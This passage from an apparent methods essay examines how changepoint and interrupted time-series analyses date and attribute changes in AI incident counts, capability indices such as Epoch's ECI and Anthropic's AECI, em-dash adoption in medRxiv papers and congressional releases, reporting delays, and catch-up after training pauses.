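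Low scores just before the break explain some of the result. Incidents rose slightly, from an average of 0.2 a month until June 2020 to 0.3 a month from July 2020 to February 2022. The average adjusted score nevertheless fell from 0.05 standard deviations below the mean to 0.83 below it, presumably because the model's prediction had grown. From March 2022, the score averaged 0.43 above the mean, so about 60% of the rise at the break only returned the score to its level before July 2020.

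At these rates, at least 40 of the 60 months before the break had no incidents. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation needs a substitute value, and the score for a month with no incidents then mostly reflects the prediction. The early part of the series is therefore a weak basis for dating a change.

### How firm is the date?

The number of breaks varied with the penalty as expected. A penalty of 0.5 divided the deepfake series into eight segments, 1.0 to 2.5 into five, 3.0 to 7.5 into three, and 8.0 to 10.0 into two. Abraham and colleagues chose the version with three segments because it lasted over the widest range of penalties. The date of the main break was less stable:

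| Setting | Main rise begins |
|---|---|
| Main analysis (penalty 3.0, stars lose half their weight in 24 months) | March 2022 |
| Lower penalty of 1.0 | October 2021, then January 2023 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Separate check with 24 months and a penalty of 3.0 | September 2021 |

The last row should match the first, because it uses the same stated penalty and the same rate of decay for stars, but it has four segments instead of three and a break six months earlier. At the lower penalty, March 2022 is no longer a break. The score instead rises in two steps, a larger one in October 2021 and a smaller one in January 2023, at the start of the year when the raw counts surged.

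The data that PELT received also depended on a setting in the count model for how much incidents vary by chance. The best-fitting value was 0.5, but Abraham and colleagues used 1.5 because values below 1.0 left the series "too smooth for downstream changepoint detection". They report that both values produced the same overall pattern of a quiet period followed by a higher level. The raw counts also show this pattern, which is much better supported than the month in which the higher level began.

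The claim that the change was irreversible needs more caution. Abraham and colleagues say that risk stayed elevated for 43 consecutive months, but they labeled every month in a segment by the segment's average, so some of those months may not have been high. When they sorted the months individually with a clustering method, 30 of the 43 fell into high-risk groups.

With five segments, the adjusted score fell back almost to its long-run mean from February 2025. The database was recording 13.2 incidents a month by then, more than in any earlier segment, but GitHub stars had grown even faster. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per tool had returned to normal or stars had merely grown faster than use of the tools.

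### Policies tested on almost no incidents

Abraham and colleagues then tested 22 laws, company policies and other measures against the adjusted deepfake score. These tests used known dates and compared the average score in the three months before each measure with the average in the three months after. The table gives a selection of their results, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Date | Change in score | Adjusted p-value |
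|---|---|---|---|
| Texas election deepfake law | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California's deepfake laws | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude from the TikTok result that early rules on platforms reduced risk, while broad frameworks could not reach the anonymous people who make deepfakes. The argument about enforcement is plausible, but the incident counts provide hardly any evidence for it. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, the three months on either side of TikTok's update would together contain fewer than two incidents on average. The counts also cover the whole database, and most of the deepfakes in it may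 have had nothing to do with TikTok.

The low p-value is weaker evidence than it seems. Consecutive empty months get very similar scores because the prediction changes slowly, and a test on three such months would treat their similarity as precision. The PELT search also dated a fall to July 2020, one month before the policy, and Abraham and colleagues describe the following period as suppressed by the pandemic.

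Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build better detection software, appears to have raised risk by almost exactly as much as TikTok's policy lowered it. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have led to more discovery by adversaries. Chance is a simpler explanation for two opposite changes of this size within eight months, when there was only about one incident every four or five months.

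Abraham and colleagues also grouped measures into four waves and compared the six months before each wave with the six months after. Risk seemed to rise by 1.12 standard deviations after the January 2022 wave, which included a technical standard for recording where media come from. The six months after that wave include the March 2022 break, so whatever caused the break makes the standard look worse. They attribute the rise to a trend already under way.

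### Epoch's break in April 2024

Measures of AI progress suit this kind of search better than rare incidents because each new frontier model adds a measurement on a common scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

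The size of the speed-up depends heavily on where the earlier period starts. In Epoch's data, the frontier stood at 125.8 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and at 127.6 in April 2024. A baseline drawn between those two values rises by only 1.7 points a year, which makes the later pace of 15 points a year about nine times as fast. The baseline is this flat because it leaves out the large jump to GPT-4 and includes the following year, when hardly any model beat it.

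Epoch AI avoided this by extending its data back to December 2021. At 8 points a year, the frontier gained about 19 points over the 28 months to April 2024. Fewer than 2 of those came after GPT-4's release, so nearly all of the earlier slope comes from older models. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The longer window is still the better baseline, but an error in a few old scores could change the 90% figure considerably.

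Later revisions to the index can have a similar effect. Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models and benchmarks, while holding Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, GPT-4's score is now 122. The index therefore rose by 8 points instead of 4.2 between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 15 months later. Revising this one score nearly doubled the pace for that period, from about 3.3 points a year to 6.3.

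Globaia puts the frontier at 174 in November 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, released 15 months earlier, or about 19 points a year. Part of this rise comes from the newest jump, and a pace measured up to the latest record is likely to be too high for the same reason that a pace measured from GPT-4 is too low.

### A sudden break or a gradual speed-up

A line with a break always fits at least as well as a single straight line, because the analyst can choose where to bend it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore compared how well several shapes, including a straight line, a hyperbola and two separate lines, predicted data not used to fit them. Epoch chose the breakpoint with the Bayesian information criterion, which, like PELT's penalty, discourages extra complexity.

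Epoch found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it tested: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, fitting two separate lines gave the best predictions. This comparison used data from 2023 onwards, so the flat year after GPT-4 probably had more influence here than in the analysis that starts in 2021.

Two lines can fit the data well even if nothing sudden happened. Suppose the pace of progress rises steadily from 6 points a year to 18 over four years. The best pair of lines breaks after two years, with slopes of 9 and 15. An analyst would report a 67% speed-up on a date when the pace was changing no faster than on any other day. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows and that detecting them needs other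 methods.

This matters when analysts use the date to find a cause. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the ECI break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same objection about time horizons. A two-line fit starts the faster trend in about February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning lie on that trend.

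Epoch's own fit for METR's time horizon gives a 40% speed-up in October 2024, which would fit well with reasoning models being the cause. The two fits date what is supposed to be the same change seven or eight months apart. There were so few frontier models in 2024 that adding or removing one could move the break from one side of o1-preview's release to the other. The dates therefore neither confirm that reasoning models caused the speed-up nor rule it out. If their effect grew gradually as companies learned to train them, the speed-up may not have an exact start date.

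The breaks in the ECI and in METR's time horizon do not necessarily confirm each other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that companies develop models with benchmarks in mind, so both measures could have sped up through a shared measurement error. If companies began to train harder on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, both measures would rise faster even if models improved no faster at other work.

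### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic applies a similar method to its own models. In its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, it scores them on an in-house version of the ECI called the AECI. It fits one line to its frontier models before a breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the slopes:

slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint ÷ points per year before it

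A ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before. The ratio depends heavily on where the breakpoint is placed when only one or two models come after it. The line that Anthropic fitted in the spring of 2026 to eight frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of extra progress at the old pace.

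To turn those five months into a faster pace, an analyst has to assume when the faster pace began. If the series was on the old line at the breakpoint, and t is the time in years from then to the new model, the ratio is:

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 ÷ (13.6 × t)

| Breakpoint before Mythos Preview | Points per year after it | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
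| 3 months | 36.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 months | 48.4 | 3.6 |

The same score can imply a speed-up of 40% or 260%, depending on where the breakpoint is placed. This calculation uses only one new model, and a line fitted to several models would be more stable. But it shows why a slope ratio means little unless the breakpoint is reported with it, and why one surprising model cannot establish a new slope.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old line. It had almost no effect on the slope ratio, because the ratio counts only models that set a new record and Mythos Preview had scored higher. This rule makes sense for measuring the frontier, but it excludes a result suggesting that Anthropic's other releases were still improving at the old pace.

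*Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have been ahead because Anthropic used more computing power to train it than its trend predicts. In that case, progress could slow again once computing power returned to trend. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would raise their scores compared with Epoch's independent tests.

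Results from later models made a single jump less likely. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. About six weeks later, METR's investigation found the speed-up of 1.9 described earlier, with a breakpoint in October 2025. According to Globaia, the fitted slopes were about 15 points a year before that date and 29 after it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

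A comparison with a longer window gives a similar result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. This somewhat reduces the worry that the shorter window happened to catch a slow period, although the longer window adds only five months.

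The choice of models makes more difference. When METR added models from other companies, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Globaia. METR considers two explanations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, some of its later speed came from closing that gap, and 1.4 is the better estimate of AI progress in general. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, their old scores were too high and 1.4 is too low. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

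### Finding the cause of a steeper slope

A slope ratio measures how much faster scores are rising, but it does not identify the cause, which could be AI systems, more staff, better ideas or more computing power. METR therefore looked for other evidence inside Anthropic and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with substantial uncertainty.

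Taken at face value, that estimate means AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, the factor is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the causes multiply instead of adding, it is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The difference is negligible compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup.

The evidence from staff is weak. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because faster work by individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. If research at Anthropic had become 12 times as fast, it would be hard to explain why its benchmark scores were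 rising only twice as fast.

METR (2026) had already made similar objections in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's case on automated research.

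The timing of the break does not establish its cause either. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. On this account, progress sped up at the October 2025 breakpoint, but AI's main contribution began later. A single slope fitted to the whole year after the breakpoint therefore combines AI's effect with that of other causes. According to NDTV, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the report by writing that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

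Two lines also cannot show whether the slope is still rising. Globaia describes two possibilities that fit the data equally well. Progress may have sped up once, in which case 2027 would bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. Or each improvement may be speeding up the next, in which case the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect four to five years of progress in 2027.

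## When the effect arrives late

A break that comes months after a release or a safeguard may still be its effect, because most effects take time to appear in the data. Three kinds of delay can separate an event from the change it causes:

- An adoption delay is the time people take to start using a new system. A model with few users causes few incidents, however dangerous it is.
- An implementation delay is the time a safeguard takes to come fully into force. A company may try a filter on a few accounts first, and a law may apply in stages.
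- A reporting delay is the time between an incident and its entry in a database.

Adoption and implementation delays make the effect happen later. If only the reporting is delayed, some recent incidents are not yet in the data, so the most recent months look safer than they were.

### Measuring too early

Suppose a safeguard eventually lowers incidents by 30%, and its effect builds up evenly over 12 months. If the count was flat beforehand, the average fall depends on when an analyst measures it:

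| Months after the start | Average fall |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 7.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 22.5% |
| 13 to 24 | 30% |

An analyst who compares the six months before the start with the six months after it measures only a quarter of the full effect and may fail to detect even that. With 100 incidents a month and only chance variation, a 7.5% fall between the two windows is about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence. The full 30% fall would be more than 5 standard errors.

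A segmented regression, which allows a jump and a new slope at the event, does not solve the problem. Nothing happened immediately, and the fall stopped growing after a year, but a regression fitted to the first 24 months after the start would show an immediate fall of 7.5 percentage points and a further 1.25 points each month. Projecting the fitted line to month 36 would give a fall of 52.5 points.

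Abraham and colleagues found no significant change in their deepfake score in the three months after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. But the Act's first prohibitions took effect only in February 2025, about three months after that window closed, so the test could have detected only an effect that came before the prohibitions applied. They based the window's length on how quickly the score's monthly values stop resembling one another, which is unrelated to how long a law takes to work.

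### Effects that come before the official date

People may also change their behaviour before a measure officially starts, which economists call anticipation. Some of the effect then falls in the pre-event window and contaminates the baseline.

Suppose incidents run at a steady 100 a month and a legislature passes a law that takes effect six months later. Companies start to comply at once, so the monthly count falls evenly to 80 by the effective date and then stays there. The true effect is a 20% fall, but an analyst who uses the 12 months before the effective date as the baseline gets an average of 95 and reports a 16% fall.

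Projecting the trend gives a worse answer. A straight line fitted to the same 12 months falls by about 1.7 incidents a month because of early compliance, and projecting it assumes that the decline would have continued without the law. The projection averages 80 incidents a month over the law's first six months, the same as the actual count, so the law seems to have no effect. Over the next six months it averages 70, so the steady count of 80 looks like a 14% rise.

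Anticipation can also exaggerate an effect. If users expect a company to withdraw a tool, they may use it more while they can, which raises the baseline and makes the later fall look larger.

The usual remedy is to end the pre-event window when people first learned of the measure. For the AI Act, that could mean April 2021, when the EU proposed it. Researchers would then have to extrapolate from the baseline over the more than three years before the Act entered into force, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

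### Em-dashes as a sign of adoption

Public data on how quickly people take up AI models are scarce, but text written with chatbots often shows signs of their use. One is the em-dash, a long dash that has no key on most keyboards and that many readers associate with chatbots. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined 69,632 papers on medRxiv, where health researchers post their work before peer review, and recorded whether each paper's Discussion section contained an em-dash. In an analysis plan registered in advance, Czuma set ChatGPT's release as the break between the before and after periods.

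A companion study, Czuma's *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (2026), covers 146,239 press releases from 480 US congressional offices. It measures em-dashes per 1,000 characters, counting only those without spaces around them because the standard press release header contains a dash with spaces.

| Year | medRxiv papers with an em-dash | Em-dashes per 1,000 characters, Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% | |
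| 2021 | 4.6% | 0.100 |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 0.104 |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.105 |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 0.116 |
| 2025 | 20.3% | 0.217 |

The medRxiv share peaked at 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. According to Czuma, about 97% of the increase in Congress came in 2025. Based on the yearly figures, 86% of the rise since 2021 came that year. By either measure, very little changed in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

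The measured size of the medRxiv effect depends on when the data end. Czuma decided in advance to call a rise of less than 2 percentage points trivial, one of 2 to 5 points moderate, and anything larger substantial. With data to the end of 2023, the rise over the period before ChatGPT would have been 0.1 points, which is trivial. With data to the end of 2024, it would have been 2.0 points, just enough to count as moderate. With data to the end of 2025, it was 7.35 points, which is substantial.

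Czuma also fitted a segmented regression to the quarterly medRxiv data, using the log odds that a paper contains an em-dash. Before the release, the slope was close to zero, at 0.010 a quarter. Afterwards, the slope was 0.199 higher, so the odds doubled about every ten months.

The same model estimates a level change of −0.80 at the release. Taken literally, this means that ChatGPT's arrival cut the share of papers with em-dashes from about 4% to about 2%, but the actual share in 2023 was 4.4%. The error arises because the model fits a single straight line to the whole period after the release, and a line fitted to a flat year followed by a steep rise starts too low. The congressional data produce the same false dip. The model estimates the level at the release as 0.76 times the earlier level, a statistically significant drop (95% interval 0.60 to 0.96), although the first quarter of 2023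 was slightly above the average of the previous two years.

Another weakness of the congressional result is that about 5% of the press releases still had a header dash after cleaning, above the 2% limit Czuma had set. Czuma therefore calls the interpretation exploratory. The leftover dashes probably matter little, since most of them have spaces and ignoring the first 200 characters of every release barely changed the estimate.

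### Why did the rise come so late?

Czuma attributes the delay to slow adoption. Professionals were cautious at first, and the models of 2024 and 2025 were much better suited to routine writing than the first ChatGPT. Papers also take months to write, so some preprints posted in early 2023 were probably drafted before ChatGPT came out.

Another possibility is that the models began to produce more em-dashes. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman claimed that his team had added more because users liked them. Training can make a large difference. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models to write short essays and found 10.6 em-dashes per 1,000 words from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and none from Meta's Llama models. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2. Freeburg did not test GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, so these results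 cannot show whether ChatGPT's rate rose.

If a later model caused the rise in em-dashes, people adopted chatbots earlier than the em-dashes suggest. Two details fit this explanation. In congressional press releases, words that language models favour began to spread in 2023 and 2024, before the em-dash did. On medRxiv, the share of papers whose authors declared using AI rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 1.2% in 2024, while the excess of em-dashes over their level before ChatGPT rose from 0.2 percentage points to 3.8. If adoption alone had driven both increases, they should have been closer to proportional. Such declarations are voluntary and rare, so this comparison is only a hint.

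The rise in Congress may also have a political explanation. A new Congress and a new administration took office in January 2025, and new staff may have brought a different style. New offices cannot account for the whole rise, because the rate also rose from 0.103 to 0.192 in the 224 offices present in every year. Among these, it rose by a factor of about 1.9 for both Democrats and Republicans. But the staff in those offices may have changed, and Czuma has no data on turnover.

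Both studies measure writing. They show that a visible result of AI use can appear a year or two after a famous release, but they don't show that harmful incidents follow the same schedule. Fraudsters may take up a new tool much faster than medical researchers or congressional staff.

### Incidents that are still missing from the record

Even an immediate effect can seem late if reports arrive slowly. The AI Incident Database keeps separate dates for the incident, the publication of each news report and the report's submission (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Editors have to review each report after it is submitted. In 2023, *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* found that most full reports in the review queue were one to two weeks old.

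Abraham and colleagues modelled the first stage for self-driving cars, from the incident to the press report. They used a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so that most delays are fairly short and a few are extremely long. The logarithm of the delay in days has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The median delay is therefore e^2.84, or 17 days. The share of incidents that the press has reported within d days is:

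share reported = Φ((ln d − 2.84) ÷ 2.59)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets.

| Days since the incident | Share reported |
|---|---|
| 30 | 59% |
| 90 | 74% |
| 180 | 82% |
| 365 | 88% |

Incidents take a median of 17 days to reach the press, but almost a fifth take more than half a year. The delay before incidents enter the database is even longer.

With delays like these, a constant rate of incidents looks like a falling one. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and an analyst counts those that the press has reported by the end of the latest month. The incidents from that month are on average only two weeks old, and the press has reported 44 of them, compared with 64 from the month before, 71 from the month before that and 81 from the sixth-latest month. If a company had introduced a safeguard that had no effect three months before the count,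 incidents would seem to have fallen by 24% compared with the three months before the safeguard.

Late entries also change published totals. Voice&Data reported in 2026 that the AI Incident Database held 346 incidents for 2025, while Stanford HAI counted 362 for that year. Late entries could explain the difference, but the two counts may also follow different rules.

An analyst might try to avoid the problem by counting incidents in the month they were reported instead of the month they happened. No month would then look incomplete, but each would mix recent and old incidents, so a sudden effect would appear gradual. Abraham and colleagues found that this choice can even reverse a trend. When they dated self-driving cases by incident, one of their models showed a significant rise over time, whereas the trend had been downward when they dated the cases by report.

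### Correcting the latest months

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they track an outbreak, and they correct recent counts with a method called nowcasting. In its simplest form, they divide by the share of cases that would normally have arrived by now:

estimated incidents = incidents reported so far ÷ share normally reported by now

If the press has reported 22 incidents from the latest month, and the share is normally 44%, the estimate is 50.

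For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues calculated the shares from the reporting delays of incidents since 2021. The press had reported half of these incidents within a day and 97.7% within four months, so they corrected only the last four months. They multiplied the newest month's count by at most five, and the typical correction should be much smaller because half of all reports arrive within a day. The limit prevents absurd estimates, but it leaves the count too low if the press has reported less than a fifth of that month's incidents.

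Nowcasting multiplies the random error in an incident count along with the count itself. If the newest month has 2 reported deepfakes, chance makes that count uncertain by about 1.4 in either direction. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 10, give or take 7. A month with no reports stays at zero whatever the multiplier. The corrected months are therefore the least reliable part of the series, though an analyst needs them most when judging a new safeguard.

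The self-driving correction may also stop too soon. Abraham and colleagues ended it after six months because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that. But their fitted curve implies that only 82% of incidents are reported within six months, and that reaching 95% takes more than three years. If the curve is right, a month treated as complete after six months is still missing nearly a fifth of its incidents.

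Abraham and colleagues warn that a few low months at the end of a series could create a false changepoint, and suggest accepting a decline only after it has lasted several months.

A change in the reporting delay at the event is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 incidents still happen every month, but a widely publicised release makes journalists faster, so they report 66 from the newest month instead of 44. Dividing by the old share of 44% gives 150, a false rise of 50%. If reporters or editors were instead overwhelmed and only 33 incidents were reported, the estimate would be 75, a false fall of 25%. The false rise disappears with time if journalists only publish the same stories sooner, but waiting doesn't help if they also cover cases they would once have ignored.

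The analyst could estimate new delays from incidents after the event, but these always look too short at first because the incidents with long delays have not yet been reported. Delays for deepfakes from before 2019 were often several years, while the median since 2021 is one day. Reporting probably did become faster, but the series ends in September 2025, so it could not contain a deepfake from 2024 that took three years to come to light. Abraham and colleagues leave delays that change over time to future work.

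### Choosing a lag

An analyst who accepts that effects can be late has to choose how long a lag to allow. The safest choice is to fix the lag in advance using facts outside the series, such as the date a law's prohibitions begin or the day a company switches a filter on for everyone. This works well for safeguards with a public timetable, but such facts rarely exist beforehand for the adoption of a new model. For example, few people in November 2022 would have predicted that em-dashes in medical papers would take more than a year to increase.

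Analysts can also leave out a transition period after the event, though Czuma did not. Leaving out the papers posted between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2023 would raise the post-release share of papers with an em-dash from 11.6% to 14.6%, and the measured increase from 7.35 to 10.4 percentage points. Leaving out a transition brings the estimate closer to the eventual effect, but it leaves less data, and the analyst must project the baseline further ahead, where it is less certain.

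A third approach keeps the transition period in the data and models the phase-in. The regression uses a variable that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the phase-in, rather than jumping to 1 at the event. For the safeguard that takes 12 months, this variable averages 0.25 in the first six months, so the observed fall of 7.5% implies a full effect of 7.5 ÷ 0.25 = 30%. This estimate is right only if the assumed phase-in is right. Assuming a six-month phase-in would give 15%, and assuming none would give 7.5%. Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies any error in the observed fall by four.

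Estimating the lag from the data avoids these assumptions, but trying many lags makes a chance match more likely, so the test has to be stricter, as in a search for changepoints. The best-fitting lag is also easy to overinterpret. Abraham and colleagues found that a two-month shift best aligned the press and official counts of self-driving incidents, and they described this as consistent with slow press coverage, although the correlation was not significant. Their press series also appears to be dated by when the incidents happened, in which case slow coverage would not have shifted it.

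The congressional study shows how much the measured effect can grow when the analyst is free to choose the lag. With the registered date of November 2022, the rate of em-dashes afterwards was 1.53 times the rate before, barely above the threshold of 1.5 that Czuma had set for a meaningful increase. With a break in January 2025, the ratio is about 2.0. Czuma added that date after seeing the data, and says so. An analyst who reported only the later date would have a stronger result and could plausibly attribute the delay to slow adoption, but a new Congress also began that month. A longer lag leaves more time for other causes to intervene. If an analyst will accept any lag, no result can count against the claim that the release had an effect.

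When adoption data exist, the analyst can relate each month's incidents to the number of people who used the model that month instead of guessing the lag. For a safeguard, the analyst can use the share of accounts it covered each month. Companies hold both kinds of data but seldom publish them by month.

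## When the series catches up after an interruption

An effect can also appear when expected and then disappear. If a safeguard only makes people put off a harmful act, incidents fall at first and later rise above their normal level. Whether an analyst reports a success or a failure then depends on whether they count incidents during the fall or during the rise.

Three different processes can produce this pattern:

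- Harmful events happen later instead of never happening. For example, a company closes the accounts of a group of scammers, and they return a month later with new ones.
- Harmful events happen as usual, but editors fall behind with the reports and later enter the whole backlog.
- A company pauses the training of its models, then progresses faster than before because chips and ideas kept accumulating during the pause.

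### Postponed events and late entries

In May 2004, the Australian government announced a payment of A$3,000 for every child born on or after 1 July. The economists Joshua Gans and Andrew Leigh estimated that parents and doctors delayed more than 1,000 births to qualify, mostly by rescheduling inductions and caesarean sections. About a quarter of these births were delayed by more than a week. More Australian children were born on 1 July 2004 than on any day in the previous thirty years.

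Australia had roughly 21,000 births a month at the time. Moving 1,000 of them from June to July leaves 20,000 in June and 22,000 in July. A comparison of the two months would show a 10% rise, although these parents had no more children than they would have had anyway. Adding the two months together removes the error, and the same approach works for any number of months:

cumulative effect = sum of (observed − expected) over every month since the event

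Suppose a database normally records 100 incidents a month. A new safeguard reduces the first month's count to 60, and the next five months have 106 each. The first month had 40 fewer incidents than normal, but 30 of those happened later, so the safeguard prevented only 10. An analyst who looked only at the first month would report a 40% fall.

The cumulative effect is harder to measure than the first fall. Even if incidents vary only by chance, a six-month total of about 600 has a typical error of about 24, so an analyst could not distinguish 10 prevented incidents from none. The immediate fall of 40, however, is four times the typical error for a single month. An analyst can therefore be confident that a safeguard had an effect at first without knowing whether it prevented any incidents overall.

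A backlog can look the same in the data. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, but the editors of a database are away for two months. When they return, they enter 150 a month for four months to clear the backlog. Counted by date of entry, the series is 0, 0, 150, 150, 150, 150, then 100. A safeguard introduced as the editors left would seem to have stopped every incident. If a model was released as they returned, it would seem to have raised incidents by 50% compared with the months before they left.

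Counting incidents by the date they happened removes this false pattern once the editors have caught up, as it does with other reporting delays. A dip and rebound caused by postponement will remain, because the postponed incidents did happen later. If a dip and rebound remain after all the reports are in, a backlog cannot have caused them.

### Two extreme cases for a training pause

A series of monthly incident counts is back on its baseline once the count returns to its usual level. But in a measure of AI progress, each gain builds on earlier ones, so if progress stops for three months and then resumes at its usual pace, the measure stays below its old trend.

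The AI Impacts essay *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified models of what happens after a pause. With pure delay, progress resumes at the old rate, so a three-month pause delays all later progress by three months. With full catch-up, progress returns to the path it would have followed without the pause. The essay places the truth between the two but does not specify where.

If s is the usual pace in points per year, h the length of the halt and r the time allowed for recovery, both in years, then:

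points lost by the restart = s × h

pace needed to recover them = s × (1 + h ÷ r)

At Epoch AI's estimated pace of about 15 ECI points a year, a three-month halt costs 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points. To regain them within six months of the restart, the index has to rise by the usual 7.5 points plus the missing 3.75. That is 11.25 points in half a year, or 22.5 a year. For an index that stood at 160 when the halt began, the two cases look like this:

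| Months since the halt began | Old trend | Pure delay | Full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.00 | 160.00 | 160.00 |
| 3 (restart) | 163.75 | 160.00 | 160.00 |
| 9 | 171.25 | 167.50 | 171.25 |
| 15 | 178.75 | 175.00 | 178.75 |

After the restart, pure delay appears as a permanent level change of −3.75 points relative to the old trend, with no change in slope. Full catch-up begins with the same level change, but the slope is 7.5 points a year steeper for six months, after which the level and slope both match the old trend again. A company that recovers only half of the loss has a permanent level change of about −1.9 points.

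A segmented regression shows this only if the halt has its own segment. Suppose an analyst has monthly readings for the full catch-up case and fits a single line from the start of the halt to month 9. The line starts 2.1 points below the old trend and rises 1.2 points a year faster. It therefore suggests a sudden loss of capability and a modest acceleration, neither of which happened.

The choice of baseline can also make a recovery look like a breakthrough. If the pre-event window covers only the halt, the baseline pace is zero, and any progress afterwards looks like an acceleration. A longer window reduces the problem but does not remove it. The 12 months before the restart contain nine months of normal progress and three of none, for a total of 11.25 points. Against that baseline, a return to the usual 15 points a year looks like a 33% speed-up, and a catch-up pace of 22.5 points a year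 looks like a doubling.

Something else often changes when training restarts. The company may have a new data centre, new safety rules or a better model to help its researchers, and an analyst could credit any of these with the faster pace. In the example, the analyst cannot tell recovery from a true acceleration by the slope alone until month 9. If the index then keeps rising by 22.5 points a year, it moves above the old trend by about 0.6 points a month, which recovery alone would not explain.

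### The case for catching up

The main argument for catch-up is that computing power can keep growing during a pause in training, as manufacturers make better chips and companies build more data centres. When training resumes, developers can use far more computing power than they had when they stopped. Researchers call this unused potential a hardware overhang. It worries people who favour a pause, because very rapid progress afterwards would leave society and safety researchers less time to adjust at each step.

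Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much of a delay more computing power could make up. The model covers AI's progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, which takes 18 months without a pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed at any given level of capability doubles every 12 months.

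In this model, a pause means a fixed amount of research that the company has to do later. Because it then has more computing power, the missed research takes less time than it would have taken during the pause. For a pause at the very beginning, with all times in months, the new date of a milestone follows from the old one:

2^(new date ÷ 12) = 2^(old date ÷ 12) + 2^(length of pause ÷ 12) − 1

With a 12-month pause, a milestone originally due in month 18 has a right-hand side of 2.83 + 2 − 1 = 3.83. The new date is 12 × log₂(3.83), or month 23.2. The company reaches the milestone 5.2 months late, not 12. The same formula gives the delay for other milestones and for a three-month pause:

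| Milestone originally due | Delay after a 3-month pause | Delay after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Month 6 | 2.2 months | 9.3 months |
| Month 12 | 1.6 months | 7.0 months |
| Month 18 | 1.1 months | 5.2 months |

The delay keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero, so the model lies between the two extreme cases. How far progress has caught up therefore depends on when a milestone was due. After a three-month pause, the company has recovered about a quarter of the lost time on milestones due in month 6 and almost two thirds on those due in month 18.

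These numbers depend on assumptions that favour catching up. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whether or not the company is training new models, and that research speed depends only on computing power and current capability. The rates come from an illustrative scenario based partly on forecasters' judgments, so the table shows how catch-up could work rather than how much to expect.

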